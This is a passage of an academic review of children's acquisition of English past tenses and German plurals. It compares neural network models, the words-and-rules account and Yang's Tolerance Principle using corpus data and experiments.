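| catch | catch (7), caught (43), catch (44), caught (52), catch (66), caught (73) |
| fly | flied (6), flew (31), flied (40), flay (42), flied (47), flew (56), flied (62), flew (70) |

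Payne objects that this is oscillation, not regression, and reports that the network shows no regression when trained on a realistic vocabulary. The table supports the first point, since Adam used irregular forms correctly for months before his first recorded error, whereas the network's first listed answer is wrong for all four verbs. Its errors on *catch* left the verb unchanged, so they aren't overregularisations. The networks in *Are we there yet?* also learned regular verbs first. After ten epochs on a somewhat longer list, they got only 6.5 per cent of the irregular verbs right.

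Epochs also don't correspond to stages of childhood. The first epoch covers every verb on the network's training list and later epochs repeat the same verbs, whereas a child's vocabulary grows from month to month. Belth and colleagues therefore think it is better to train a separate network fully on each vocabulary size and test it on new verbs than to track a half-trained network's accuracy on its training list.

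Much of the switching may be a by-product of training. The network adjusts its weights after every 20 verbs, or about 160 times an epoch. If *clung* and *clinged* are almost equally probable, an adjustment for unrelated verbs can change which one the network produces.

In their defence, Kirov and Cotterell say that they are not making a strong claim about how children learn, and that the oscillation does not occur with every irregular verb. It was also reasonable to look at training verbs, because *goed* is a sign of regression only in a learner who already knows *went*. Belth and colleagues do the same when they look for a U-shape in their own model. Real children also alternate between correct and regularized forms. Abe's month-by-month record was chaotic for most verbs, and Brian went on mixing *came* and *comed* for nearly a year. The network's behaviour is much more like this middle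 period than like the correct use that comes before it.

A network can also regress when its training data stay the same. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained small networks to reproduce a wave-shaped curve with one short stretch raised by 0.8 as the exception. The networks' output on that stretch first rose by about 0.65, then sank to 0.43 as the rest of the curve improved, and finally came close to 0.8. These figures are averages over 20 runs, so random swings can't explain the drop. It was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5 per cent of the training points, and it almost vanished at 40 per cent. One of the four curves tested showed practically no drop.

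Kirov and Cotterell saw no dip across the irregular verbs as a group, although these make up about 4 per cent of their list and one might have expected a large dip from their rarity alone. One possible reason is that Sabatelli's exceptions lie side by side and all shift by the same amount, so a network can learn them together early on. English irregular verbs change in many different ways, and learning *sang* does not help a network with *went*.

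## The case for memory plus a rule

In *Words and Rules*, Pinker bases the words-and-rules view on two abilities that all language depends on: memorising arbitrary pairings of sound and meaning, and combining words and parts of words by rule. *Went* is a memorised word that includes the meaning "past". *Walked* can be formed by the rule for -ed, which applies to anything the speaker treats as a verb, whatever it sounds like. On this view, a child never has to fit the two forms into the same network.

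### Blocking and failed recall

A speaker with such a rule could say *goed* as easily as *walked*. Linguists say adults avoid *goed* through blocking, which means that the rule doesn't apply when they remember a past tense for the verb. Marcus and colleagues add that recall sometimes fails, and that the rule then applies by default. They illustrate this with *shend*, an old verb meaning "to shame". Its past tense is *shent*, but most people would guess *shended* because they have never heard *shent*. Someone who hears *shent* just once today may well say *shended* again if asked in two years. Young children are in much the same position with many ordinary verbs.

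The invented figures below show how this could work for one child and one verb, *hold*, when the child is talking about the past.

| Age | Has the -ed rule | Says *held* | Says *hold* | Says *holded* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | Yes | 99% | 0% | 1% |

At two, the child has no rule and uses the plain verb *hold* when *held* doesn't come to mind. At three, the child recalls *held* more often but has now learned the rule, so each failure of recall produces *holded*. By six, the child has heard *held* so often that recall rarely fails. If we count only past forms, as Marcus and colleagues do, the child goes from 100 per cent correct to 90 and then to 99, a U-shape. If we also count plain verbs, as Kuczaj does, the same child improves steadily from 60 to 90 to 99.

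Blocking also explains how children can stop making these errors without much help from correction. Every *held* they hear strengthens the memory that blocks *holded*. In a conversation that Marcus and colleagues quote, a child says that her teacher "holded the baby rabbits". The adult then asks two questions containing *held*, but the child still says, "No, she holded them loosely." The example shows how little a correction can achieve, but it is also a slight problem for the recall account, since the child had just heard the right form twice.

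### Which verbs children get wrong

If children usually recall the irregular forms they have learned, errors should be rare overall and more common on verbs they seldom hear. Marcus and colleagues compared how often Abe overregularised each verb with how often his parents used its past tense, and found a correlation of −0.45. For 18 other children, they used a pooled count of adult speech, and the correlation was negative for every child, averaging −0.33. Frequency matters, but correlations of this size leave most of the differences between verbs unexplained. Brian's long trouble with *come* is one example.

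Frequency can't distinguish the two views, because a network also learns *went* better when it trains on it more often. Verbs that sound alike are a better test. In both views, *sting* should benefit from irregular verbs that rhyme with it and change in the same way, such as *swing*. But if regular forms are in the same network, an irregular verb that rhymes with many regular ones should also get -ed by mistake more often.

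Marcus and colleagues found that ten children made slightly fewer errors on verbs that rhyme with common irregular verbs (an average correlation of −0.08, negative for nine of the ten), while rhyming with regular verbs made no reliable difference (0.04). This fits the words-and-rules view, although the evidence is a very weak effect compared with no reliable one.

The protection that irregular verbs get from similar ones suggests that memory links them instead of just listing them. In this view, similar pairs of present and past forms strengthen one another, and *sang* and *rang* can occasionally lead a child to say *brang* for *brought*. Such errors are very rare because a child who recalls no past form can always add *-ed*. Adults, who know more irregular verbs, may find it easier to come up with *glang* as the past tense of the made-up verb *gling*.

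Other evidence comes from the way children form compound words. English speakers can say *mice-infested* but not *rats-infested*, supposedly because they build such compounds from stored words and form *rats* by a rule. The psychologist Peter Gordon found that children would say *mice-eater* but never *rats-eater*, and that even children who said *mouses* avoided *mouses-eater*.

Karin Stromswold examined 40,000 sentences by children containing *do*, *have* and *be*. The children overregularised these verbs at ordinary rates when they were main verbs, but never when they were auxiliaries (the *did* in "did you go?"). The irregular forms are identical in both uses, so poor memory for *did* can't explain the difference. A network that receives only the sounds of a verb couldn't reproduce the difference.

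Marcus and colleagues add that if a designer adjusts a network until it memorises some verbs and applies a general pattern to the rest, as a child does, the design explains that behaviour.

### The 2002 exchange

In 2002, Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman debated these questions in print with McClelland and the neuropsychologist Karalyn Patterson. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson draw three predictions from the words-and-rules view. Children should start using -ed suddenly, speakers should apply it to all verbs in the same way, and brain damage or a genetic fault should be able to impair it while sparing irregular forms. In the association view, children should start using -ed gradually, a verb's similarity to other verbs should influence how speakers use -ed, and damage should not affect one kind of verb so selectively.

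Pinker had called the discovery of the rule an "epiphany", and the main evidence for a sudden start came from Adam. His use of -ed where the sentence required it rose from 0 to 100 per cent in a three-month period that included his first error, but the figure of 100 per cent came from only eight verb uses. James Hoeffner, whose reanalysis McClelland and Patterson cite, replied that one could equally pick a six-month period in which Adam's use rose from 24 to 44 per cent. The change took about a year for each of Adam, Eve and Sarah, and it looks even slower in Hoeffner's recount.

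This is good evidence against a sudden change in what children say, but weaker evidence against a rule, because a child could discover the rule in a day and apply it unreliably for months. Marcus and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility. Pinker and Ullman don't include a sudden start among their theory's key predictions. But if the theory is compatible with both a sudden and a gradual start, neither is evidence for it.

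Pinker's side drew its evidence on whether speakers treat all verbs alike from Prasada and Pinker's experiments with invented verbs, some as odd as *ploamph*. People were more willing to use an irregular form when the invented verb resembled known irregular verbs, but resemblance to known regular verbs did not seem to make them more willing to add -ed. Prasada and Pinker got the result for -ed only after subtracting people's ratings of how natural the plain verbs sounded, and McClelland and Patterson suspect that this removed a real effect. They point to a study by Albright and Hayes that used only natural-sounding invented verbs. The study's list of real verbs included over 300 that end in sounds like those at the end of *rush* and *laugh*, all of them regular, and people rated -ed higher on invented verbs with such reliable endings.

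Meaning also affected which past tense people chose when Michael Ramscar gave them the invented verb *frink* in several contexts. They typically chose *frank* when it seemed to mean something like drinking, and chose *frinked* more often when it seemed to mean something like blinking. According to Shirai and Anderson, children's early past tenses mostly describe brief events with a result, as in "I dropped it".

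Pinker and Ullman have a partial answer, because they never denied that people store some regular forms. If people remember *rushed* and *laughed*, those memories could make -ed sound better on a similar new verb. In Ramscar's experiment, the unfamiliar meaning may have made *frank* less likely to come to mind. These explanations are plausible, but they make the two views harder to tell apart.

The evidence from brain damage looked more decisive at first. Ullman and colleagues described a patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere who produced 69 per cent of irregular past tenses correctly, but only 20 per cent of regular ones and 5 per cent of those for invented verbs. Patients who struggle to find words tend instead to have more trouble with irregular verbs than with regular ones.

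McClelland and Patterson think the trouble with regular verbs came from pronunciation. The regular past tenses in Ullman's test ended in 2.0 consonants on average, and the irregular ones in 1.2. With Helen Bird and others, they identified ten patients who scored higher on irregular verbs (37 per cent) than on regular ones (20 per cent). On a new list that matched the two kinds for difficulty of pronunciation, the patients scored 26 per cent on irregular verbs and 29 per cent on regular ones. They still did better on irregular verbs when reading aloud (41 per cent to 27), which the researchers attributed to past tenses like *rose* and *ground* that are also names of things.

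McClelland and Patterson point to a network by Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg to explain the opposite pattern. The network uses a verb's meaning to help distinguish irregular verbs from regular ones, so damage to its meaning units hurts irregular verbs most. Pinker and Ullman object that these units are really a mental dictionary, because each verb has its own unit. That is a fair criticism of the model, since separate units can't represent how similar two verbs are in meaning. McClelland and Patterson planned to replace them with units that could represent this similarity.

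Affected members of a family with an inherited speech disorder had equal trouble with regular and irregular verbs on a longer, better-controlled test. Earlier evidence had suggested that the family was another case of selective damage.

McClelland and Patterson also argue that the words-and-rules view makes no use of what irregular verbs have in common with regular ones. *Kept* has a changed vowel, but it ends in t just as a regular past tense of *keep* would. Of 181 irregular verbs, 59 per cent have past tenses ending in t or d, and nearly all the others keep the consonants of the plain verb. A single network can use what it learns from *walked* to produce most of *kept*, whereas a child with separate systems has to memorise the whole word. Marcus and colleagues suggest that rules that have since died out may have created pairs like *keep* and *kept*, and that the pairs that survived were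 easy to remember. That could explain the resemblance, but children might still use it.

In *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (2014), Seidenberg and Plaut returned to the dispute twelve years later and defended the association view, though they write that it is unclear who won. They think the 1986 network mattered because it used one procedure for *baked*, *took* and invented verbs, and because little in it apart from the coding of sounds was specific to language. They also favour working models over theories stated only in words, since a modeller has to specify details that such theories can leave open. For example, the words-and-rules view doesn't determine the recall rates in the *hold* example or the age at which the rule appears, so both had to be assumed.

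### German plurals as a test

English is a poor language for deciding between a rule and a habit of copying the majority, because -ed could come from either. It applies to 86 per cent of the 1,000 most common verbs, a figure McClelland and Patterson take from Pinker. A child who has a rule and a child who follows the most common pattern will both say *ricked*. A better test needs a rare ending that speakers still apply to all sorts of new words.

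In *German inflection*, Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues (1995) argued that the German plural -s is such an ending. Only about 4 per cent of German nouns take it in one standard count, or 7.2 per cent according to a conference paper on the same work, also called *German Inflection*. Yet Germans add it to surnames (the Mann family are *die Manns*, but the plural of *Mann*, "man", is *Männer*), shortened words and many recent borrowings. These words have little in common, so a network that generalises from frequent or similar examples should have trouble learning when to use -s.

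To test this, the researchers invented 24 nouns. Half rhymed with real German words, as *Bral* does with *Fall*, and half, such as *Fnöhk*, did not. If -s is the default, people should prefer it for nouns unlike any they remember. Forty-eight people rated the possible plurals in sentences, and -s got the highest rating for seven of the twelve non-rhyming nouns but only two of the twelve rhyming ones.

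Later studies found a much smaller preference for -s. In *Inflecting when there's no majority*, McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) asked 150 German speakers to form plurals of the same nouns, presented on their own and with the neuter article *das*. They then gave the nouns to 25 networks of Kirov and Cotterell's design, each trained on 8,694 German nouns.

| Ending | Example | Share of German nouns | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, unusual nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, unusual nouns |
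| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -(e)n | Strasse, Strassen | 48% | 25.0% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| -e | Hund, Hunde | 27% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| No ending | Daumen, Daumen | 17% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| -er | Kind, Kinder | 4% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| -s | Auto, Autos | 4% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The speakers used -s more often for unusual nouns, but still only 6.4 per cent of the time, which is very little for an ending that is supposed to apply whenever memory fails. Their use of -(e)n increased much more for these nouns. The 1995 ratings may have been high partly because some of the sentences presented the nouns as family names, which always take -s in German. McCurdy and colleagues also cite a study of 585 speakers that found less use of -s than the ratings had suggested and concluded that -(e)n, -e and -s are all productive. Zaretsky, Müller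 and Lange (2016), in *No default plural marker in Modern High German*, also reject a single default.

The networks also did badly, but for a different reason. They used -e, the most common plural among the neuter nouns in the training data, for over 90 per cent of the unusual nouns. People gave more varied answers and turned to -(e)n and -s for unusual nouns, while the networks used both endings less. This is close to what Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues had predicted for networks, although their account of -s as the only default doesn't fit the speakers.

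A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, because McCurdy and colleagues found consistent results with a list of about 65,000 nouns. Rarity doesn't fully explain the trouble with -s either. On real nouns held out of training, the networks got 56 per cent of the -s plurals right, compared with 85 per cent of the -er plurals, which are about as rare.

Adding a default rule doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn tested three simple models that chose a German noun's plural ending from its sounds. The best, a small network, was right for 83.5 per cent of new nouns, and all three did better than a model that combined learned associations with a default rule. But these were real nouns, few of which take the default -s, so the test is better evidence of overall accuracy than of how speakers treat strange words.

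A network can also resemble people for the wrong reason. Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, trained a simpler recurrent network on about 46,000 German nouns. It chose the right plural ending for 92.3 per cent of held-out nouns. It also used -s surprisingly often for the invented nouns, and at first it seemed to do so more for the unusual ones than for the rhyming ones. This difference proved unreliable when the researchers trained 95 more networks.

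Dankers and colleagues traced the networks' frequent use of -s to word length. German nouns that take -s averaged 8 letters in the training data, compared with about 11 for nouns in general, and the invented nouns averaged 4.6. To test this, they made real nouns longer by putting another noun in front, as in English *lake house*. A German compound normally takes the plural of its last part, so the ending should have stayed the same, but the networks used -s less often.

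The networks also relied on grammatical gender and a noun's last few letters, the same clues that Belth and colleagues' rule-learning program uses. That program chose the right ending for 89.0 per cent of the held-out nouns, so the two approaches have similar accuracy on real words.

The newer Transformer design didn't solve the problem. *Falling Through the Gaps* reports that a Transformer trained on 4,000 German nouns supplied -s for only 21 per cent of the held-out nouns that take it, and a recurrent network for 29 per cent. Both were right for about 90 per cent of the nouns that take -(e)n. Neither came close to matching German speakers' answers on the invented nouns.

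### How the child arrives at the rule

The words-and-rules explanation of *goed* assumes that the child already has the rule. Marcus and colleagues suppose that children extract the rule from regular forms they have heard over time. They don't specify how many forms a child needs, or how the child works out that -ed, rather than the vowel change in *sang*, is the general pattern.

The best predictor they found of when the errors begin was whether a child had stopped using plain verbs for the past. Adam and Sarah both began to use irregular past forms in 90 per cent of the places that required them at about the time of their first recorded errors. Eve came close, with rates between 75 and 100 per cent in the three months ending with her first recorded error. This makes sense if a child who still treats past marking as optional can say *come* when she can't recall *came*. But this timing marks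 only when failed recall starts to produce errors, and the child could have learned the rule well before then.

Memorising the exceptions and applying a rule to everything else works only if the child already knows which words are exceptions. This problem is more obvious in German, which has five plural endings, none of them used for a majority of nouns. A child has to decide which endings to extend to new nouns, and to which nouns.

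Speakers also seem to have no rule for some words. *Falling Through the Gaps* describes 63 Russian verbs, including the verb for "to vacuum", that have no accepted form for "I" in the present tense. Russian speakers struggle to supply one, but both kinds of network produced forms. A speaker with a default rule should be able to produce these forms too, so the words-and-rules view also needs an explanation of why some patterns never become rules.

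## The case for a rule that tolerates a limited number of exceptions

A child who has heard *walked*, *sang* and *went* has to work out which pattern to extend to new verbs. Yang (2016), in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, proposes that this depends on how many exceptions each pattern has. A rule that could apply to N words is productive only if e, the number of exceptions among them, is no greater than N divided by its natural logarithm:

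e ≤ N / ln N

Yang calls this the Tolerance Principle. For 100 verbs, the limit is 21.7 exceptions. If there are more, the child memorises the past tense of every verb, including the regular ones, and has no rule for a new one. That would explain why some patterns never become rules, as with the Russian verbs that have no accepted form for "I". Each verb counts only once, so a child who hears *walked* a thousand times has still heard just one verb that takes -ed.

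### Why the limit is N divided by ln N

Yang assumes that a speaker finds a past tense by going through a mental list one entry at a time. Without a rule, the list contains all N verbs, the most frequent first. With a rule, it contains only the exceptions, also in order of frequency, and the speaker adds -ed after reaching the end without finding the verb. The exceptions have to come before the rule because otherwise the speaker would say *goed* instead of *went*.

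A rule shortens the list, but the speaker must then check every exception before producing a regular verb. If *want* is tenth on the full list and there are 50 exceptions, the rule makes *want* slower to produce. Yang proposes that learners adopt a rule when it makes the average search faster.

The average number of steps depends on how often people use each word. Yang assumes Zipf's law, under which the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. In a list of N words, the word in position i then has a probability of 1/(i × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Reaching that word takes i steps, so each word adds 1/H to the average, and the average for the full list is N/H steps.

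With a rule, an exception takes e/Hₑ steps on average, where Hₑ is the same sum up to e, and a regular verb takes e steps. Yang weights these two times by the shares of exceptions and regular verbs in the vocabulary:

average steps with a rule = (e/N) × (e/Hₑ) + (1 − e/N) × e

For 100 verbs, the full list takes 19.3 steps. A rule with 10 exceptions takes 9.3 steps, one with 23 takes 19.1, and one with 24 takes 19.8, so the rule is faster than the list only up to 23 exceptions. The formula N / ln N is a simpler approximation that replaces H with the logarithm.

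The weighting rests on a second assumption about frequency, that the share of verbs that are exceptions equals the share of occasions on which a speaker needs an exception. This is right only if exceptions are no more common in speech than other verbs, but English irregular verbs are much more common. Yang argues that this difference hardly changes the limit, but its effect can be large.

### The limit for English verbs

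Yang extracted the past tenses from five million words of North American speech to children in the CHILDES database, roughly what many children hear in a year. The table starts with the most frequent verbs, which children are likely to learn first.

| Most frequent past-tense verbs | Irregular verbs among them | Limit | Is -ed productive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 54 | 21.7 | No |
| 200 | 76 | 37.7 | No |
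| 300 | 92 | 52.6 | No |
| 500 | 103 | 80.5 | No |
| 800 | 121 | 119.7 | No |
| 1,022 | 127 | 147.5 | Yes |

The -ed rule is first within the limit at 823 verbs, 122 of them irregular. The limit grows more slowly than the vocabulary, so the share of exceptions allowed falls from 22 per cent at 100 verbs to 16 per cent at 500 and 14.5 per cent (about 145 verbs) at 1,000. Yang suggests that the larger share allowed in small vocabularies helps to explain why young children learn grammar so well. It doesn't help them much with -ed, because more than half of the 100 most frequent verbs are irregular.

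Whether -ed passes can depend on a handful of verbs. For the 411 past-tense verbs from the speech of eight children's parents, the limit is 68.3 exceptions, and 69 of the verbs are irregular, so -ed just fails. With six more regular verbs, the limit would be 69.1 and -ed would pass. But if the 69 irregular verbs are also the 69 most frequent, which is closer to the truth than an even spread, the average search under Zipf's law takes 29 steps with a rule and 62 without one. The rule is then much faster for the same 411 verbs, even though it fails under the simple formula.

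Rumelhart and McClelland's network would also have failed the test. About four-fifths of its 420 training verbs were regular, so about 84 were irregular, more than the limit of 69.5 for a vocabulary that size. A learner that followed the principle would have needed about 107 more regular verbs before adding -ed to new ones. The network produced forms like *goed* anyway, so it must have generalised for some other reason.

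The principle also applies to patterns among the irregular verbs. Of the 500 most frequent verbs, five end in -ing. Three of them follow *sing*, *sang* (*ring*, *sing* and *spring*), and the two exceptions, *bring* and *swing*, are within the limit of 3.1. Among the top 800, eight verbs end in -ing and five are exceptions, which is over the limit of 3.8. Yang thinks children may briefly treat the pattern as a rule, which would explain why so many of their rare irregular errors involve *bring*. In the North American recordings in CHILDES, children said *brought* 95 times, *bringed* 6 times and *brang* or *brung* 9 times.

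By the same reasoning, a child who knows the 100 most frequent verbs should treat the change from *fly* to *flew* as a rule. Five of the eight verbs it could apply to change this way, and *cry*, *lie* and *try* are the exceptions. Yet nobody has recorded a child saying *lew* for *lied*. Yang suggests that children may lose this rule before they begin to use the past tense, but that explanation makes the prediction very hard to test.

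Noun plurals are a better case for the principle. Children usually learn the plural -s before -ed, although parents in Yang's data use plural nouns about a fifth less often than past tenses. Adam said *peoples* three months before his first error on a verb. By then he had used 431 nouns that can take a plural, and only 10 were irregular, well below the limit of 71 exceptions. This is good evidence that exceptions matter more here than how often a child hears the ending. However, any learner that exceptions slow down, including a network, should also learn -s first.

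### Testing the limit on individual children

If the first overregularisation means that a child has the rule, the number of irregular verbs the child knows should be within the limit by then. Yang counted 300 verbs in Adam's transcripts up to his first error, including 57 irregular ones, which is slightly over the limit of 52.6. Yang argues that recordings miss more regular verbs than irregular ones, because regular verbs are rarer. This is believable, since Adam would have needed to know only 31 more regular verbs to be within the limit. But Marcus and colleagues counted 185 verbs over the same period, 68 of them irregular, which is well over the limit of 35 for a list of that size.

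Eve is a harder case for the rule because Yang found 49 irregular verbs among the 163 in her recordings, and the limit for 163 verbs is 32 exceptions. For the rule to tolerate all 49, she would have needed to know another 113 regular verbs, about as many as the 114 on tape. Yang argues that she did know many more, since she used a new word every 12 words on average, compared with every 19 for Adam. But her sample was a third as long as his, and new words come faster in a shorter sample. Abe's recordings don't help settle this because he was already saying *falled* when they began.

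An undated draft, *Testing Tolerance Principle on Corpus Data*, extends the test to eight children. It reports that Eve had said *seed* two months before the error Yang used. In the draft's counts of the verbs each child had used by the first error, only Peter is within the limit, with 67 irregular verbs out of 424. Counting the parents' verbs instead gives the same result.

The draft argues that the simple formula is the wrong test because its assumptions about frequency don't hold in real speech. It therefore directly compares search times with and without a rule, using how often each child said each verb. In the version closest to Yang's, the rule is faster for all eight children. For Adam, the search takes 33.8 steps without a rule and 13.7 with one.

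That result depends on a mistake. For a regular verb, the draft counts only the time it takes to find an average irregular one, whereas in Yang's model the speaker has to check the whole list of exceptions first. For Adam, that takes 62 steps each time he uses a regular verb, and regular verbs made up 46 per cent of his verb uses. Irregular verbs took about 9.3 steps each, so his average with a rule is about 33.7 steps, almost the same as without one. With the same correction, the rule is faster for Adam, Sarah, Peter and April, but slower for Eve, Naomi, Allison and Fraser. These recordings therefore support the principle much less than the draft claims, though they are too incomplete to refute it.

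### Why learners might differ

Two children may acquire the same rule at different vocabulary sizes, depending on the order in which they learn words. Kodner (2022), in *Modeling the Relationship between Input Distributions and Learning Trajectories*, calculated how much difference this order makes, using 90 imaginary words, 18 of them exceptions. The limit for 90 words is 20 exceptions, so every learner eventually acquires the rule. His simulated learners tended to learn frequent words first.

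When the exceptions were the 18 most frequent words, almost no learner had the rule while they knew between 20 and 80 words, and then all of them quickly acquired it. When the exceptions were the rarest words, every learner had the rule from the start. When half the exceptions were among the most frequent words and half among the rarest, many learners acquired the rule, lost it and acquired it again. The number of exceptions stays close to the limit throughout in this last case, so one or two words can determine whether a child generalises.

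English past tenses resemble the first case. Kodner predicts that children will differ little from one another and will acquire -ed when they know 400 to 500 verbs. That is about half of Yang's 823, probably in large part because Kodner's list of verbs has fewer irregulars, 98 out of 1,328 compared with 127 out of 1,022 in Yang's. Both lists come from CHILDES. For the *sing*, *sang* pattern, Kodner predicts that children will vary at first, but that none will treat it as a rule once they know about twelve verbs of that kind.

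Both figures for -ed are well above the 200 or so verbs that Marcus and colleagues estimated for Adam and Sarah just before their first errors. Kodner says it is not yet clear whether his prediction fits real children, and points out that children know more verbs than they say. For the prediction to fit Adam and Sarah, they would have to have known at least twice as many verbs as estimated, and the estimates already allow for some verbs that were never recorded.

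### Experiments with invented languages

Researchers can avoid guessing at learners' vocabularies by teaching them a small invented language. In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport taught nine invented nouns to fifteen children aged five to eight. In the first version of the language, five nouns formed their plural with *ka* and the other four each had their own ending. In the second, three nouns took *ka* and the other six each had their own ending. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions, so children should learn a rule only from the first version.

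Each child heard 72 sentences, with pictures of one object or several, and then had to give the plural of six new nouns. The *ka* nouns were always the most frequent. Twenty adults did the same task online.

| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of plurals heard with *ka* | 75% | 58.3% |
| Children's use of *ka* on new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
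| Children who always used *ka* | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Adults' use of *ka* on new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |

The principle predicts the children's all-or-nothing answers. The children also can't have been copying the ending they heard most, because *ka* was the most common ending in both versions. The adults used *ka* roughly as often as they had heard it. But the experiment had only seven or eight children in each group, and it can't distinguish Yang's limit from a simple majority rule, since five nouns out of nine are a majority and three are not. A version with four regular nouns and five exceptions couldn't distinguish them either. That would take a larger set of words, in which a pattern can cover a majority and still have more exceptions than the limit allows.

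Shi and Emond ran such a test with fourteen-month-olds in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) reports that the infants heard 16 sentences, most of which followed a word-order rule. The principle's limit for 16 sentences is 5.8 exceptions. Infants generalised the rule when it had 5 exceptions, but not when it had 6, although 10 of the 16 sentences still followed it. They did about as well with 5 exceptions as with none. Neither a majority rule nor a gradual decline in generalisation can explain this. This is the best evidence for the principle so far, though it comes from infants' reactions to word order rather than from children producing past tenses.

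Both experiments support the formula more than the reasoning behind it. In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, Yang points out that the infants heard the words equally often, contrary to Zipf's law. In the experiment with nouns, the five regular nouns were the most frequent, so a child who minimised search time would have listed all nine nouns instead of forming a rule that required searching through the four rarer exceptions first. The children formed the rule anyway. Yang writes that "an idealized model of the reality does better than reality itself" and has no firm explanation. One suggestion is that the mind ranks words in a list that follows Zipf's law even when the speech a child hears does not.

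### A program that searches for rules

The principle can test a rule but doesn't say where the rule comes from. Somebody first has to propose "add -ed to verbs" and decide which verbs it covers. Belth and colleagues wrote a program that does this by itself. It receives pairs such as *walk* and *walked*, labelled as past tense, plural or -ing form, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It proposes the most common ending in its current set of words as the rule.
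2. It counts the words that don't take that ending. If they are within the limit, it keeps the rule and memorises the exceptions.
3. If there are too many, it splits the set in two by a label or by the words' final sounds, choosing the split that gives one group the most consistent ending.
4. It repeats the procedure on each group until it finds a rule or has no way left to split the words, in which case it memorises them.

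The program groups final sounds such as k, p and f together because verbs ending in each of them usually take a t sound in the past tense. It isn't told which consonants are voiceless. It uses the group only if there are few enough exceptions of both kinds: verbs that end in these sounds but don't take t, and verbs that take t but don't end in them. Given 1,000 English past tenses, it learned the three pronunciations of -ed.

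To imitate children with growing vocabularies, Belth and colleagues trained the program on samples of 50 to 1,000 words and repeated this 100 times. It learned the plural -s and the -ing ending from the smallest samples, and consistently learned -ed by around 500 words. The samples also contained plurals and -ing forms, so if they had the same mix as the full list, only about 115 of those 500 words were past tenses.

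This is far fewer than Yang's 823 verbs, perhaps because the program can learn the t and d endings separately. Each of these rules covers fewer verbs and has its own limit on exceptions, so one may stay within its limit when a single rule for all verbs would not. The number of verbs a learner needs therefore depends on whether -ed is one rule or three.

Before the program found a rule, it memorised every verb in its training set and got the irregular ones right. As the training set grew, its accuracy on the irregular verbs it had trained on fell twice and then recovered. The two falls came with the largest gains on new verbs, which suggests that the program had just learned the t and d rules. This resembles the children's U-shape, but the explanation is incomplete, because it isn't obvious why a program that is supposed to memorise the exceptions to each rule would add -ed to an irregular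 verb from its own training set.

A learner can also split words into groups to learn German plurals, where no ending has a majority. In Yang's count of 458 common nouns from speech to children, the largest group, with -(e)n, has 172 nouns. That leaves 286 exceptions, far more than the limit of about 75. If a learner divides the nouns by gender and final sounds, most of them fall under narrower rules, and -s remains as the ending for the rest. The program found this arrangement when trained on 442 nouns, but with samples of up to 400 nouns, only about a fifth of its simulated children learned -s.

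Belth and colleagues also tested the program on the 24 invented German nouns. Like the speakers McCurdy and colleagues tested, it used -(e)n and -s more often for unusual nouns than for rhyming ones, and its output correlated with the speakers' answers for every ending except -e. But the program wasn't given the nouns' gender, which the speakers knew. When it was given the gender, which was neuter, it used -s for 44 per cent of the unusual nouns, far more often than the speakers did.

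### Objections and Yang's replies

Critics have asked which words belong in N. Adele Goldberg objected that English speakers freely say words like *pre-Trump*, although they have never heard *pre-* with most of the nouns they know. If all those nouns counted as exceptions, nobody could learn the prefix. Yang replied in 2018 that a word counts only once the learner has heard it in the relevant form, so a verb heard only in the present tense gives no evidence about -ed. His answer is sensible, but it conflicts with the test on Adam, for which Yang counted every verb the boy had used in any form.

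Yang also thinks that learners probably stop counting at a few hundred words, since it is hard to believe that anyone keeps track of more. That limit fits the size of a three-year-old's vocabulary but conflicts with Yang's own table, in which -ed still has too many exceptions at 800 verbs. A child who learned verbs in the table's order and stopped counting at 500 would never acquire the rule.

Vsevolod Kapatsinski, and separately Eva Wittenberg and Ray Jackendoff, doubted that people search memory one word at a time, because the brain does many things in parallel. Yang answered that a parallel brain can still work through a sequence, as when someone recites the digits of pi. He also cited data on how quickly people recognise nearly 40,000 English words. A word's frequency rank predicted recognition time better than its frequency did, as one would expect if people search a ranked list. But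 recognising a word differs from finding its past tense, and other kinds of memory could also make people slower to recognise rarer words.

Kapatsinski also objected to the sharp cut-off. In his experiment, adults who learned an invented language extended its patterns to varying degrees instead of always or never. Yang replied that adults approach such tasks differently from children, and Schuler and colleagues' results support that claim.

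More recent work with adults raises the same problem. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught 100 adults a language with two plural endings, which they saw equally often. For one group, eight nouns took one ending and four took the other. A rule covering 12 nouns can have up to 4.8 exceptions, so the ending with eight nouns should have become a full rule. Instead, the adults roughly matched what they had seen, with a slight preference for the ending they had met on more of the rarer nouns. Yang has also argued that the principle holds for learners of all ages, so he can't entirely set such results aside.

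Not every learning system shows a sharp limit, either. Friedman and colleagues trained many copies of a small language model, BabyBERTa, on made-up sentences with different numbers of exceptions to a word-order rule. The model often learned the rule even when the exceptions were well over the limit, and its accuracy didn't drop significantly at the limit in any of six tests. It also needed far more data than the infants. After four passes through 4,000 training sentences, it had learned nothing, even when there were no exceptions.

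## Whether a growing vocabulary brings on the errors

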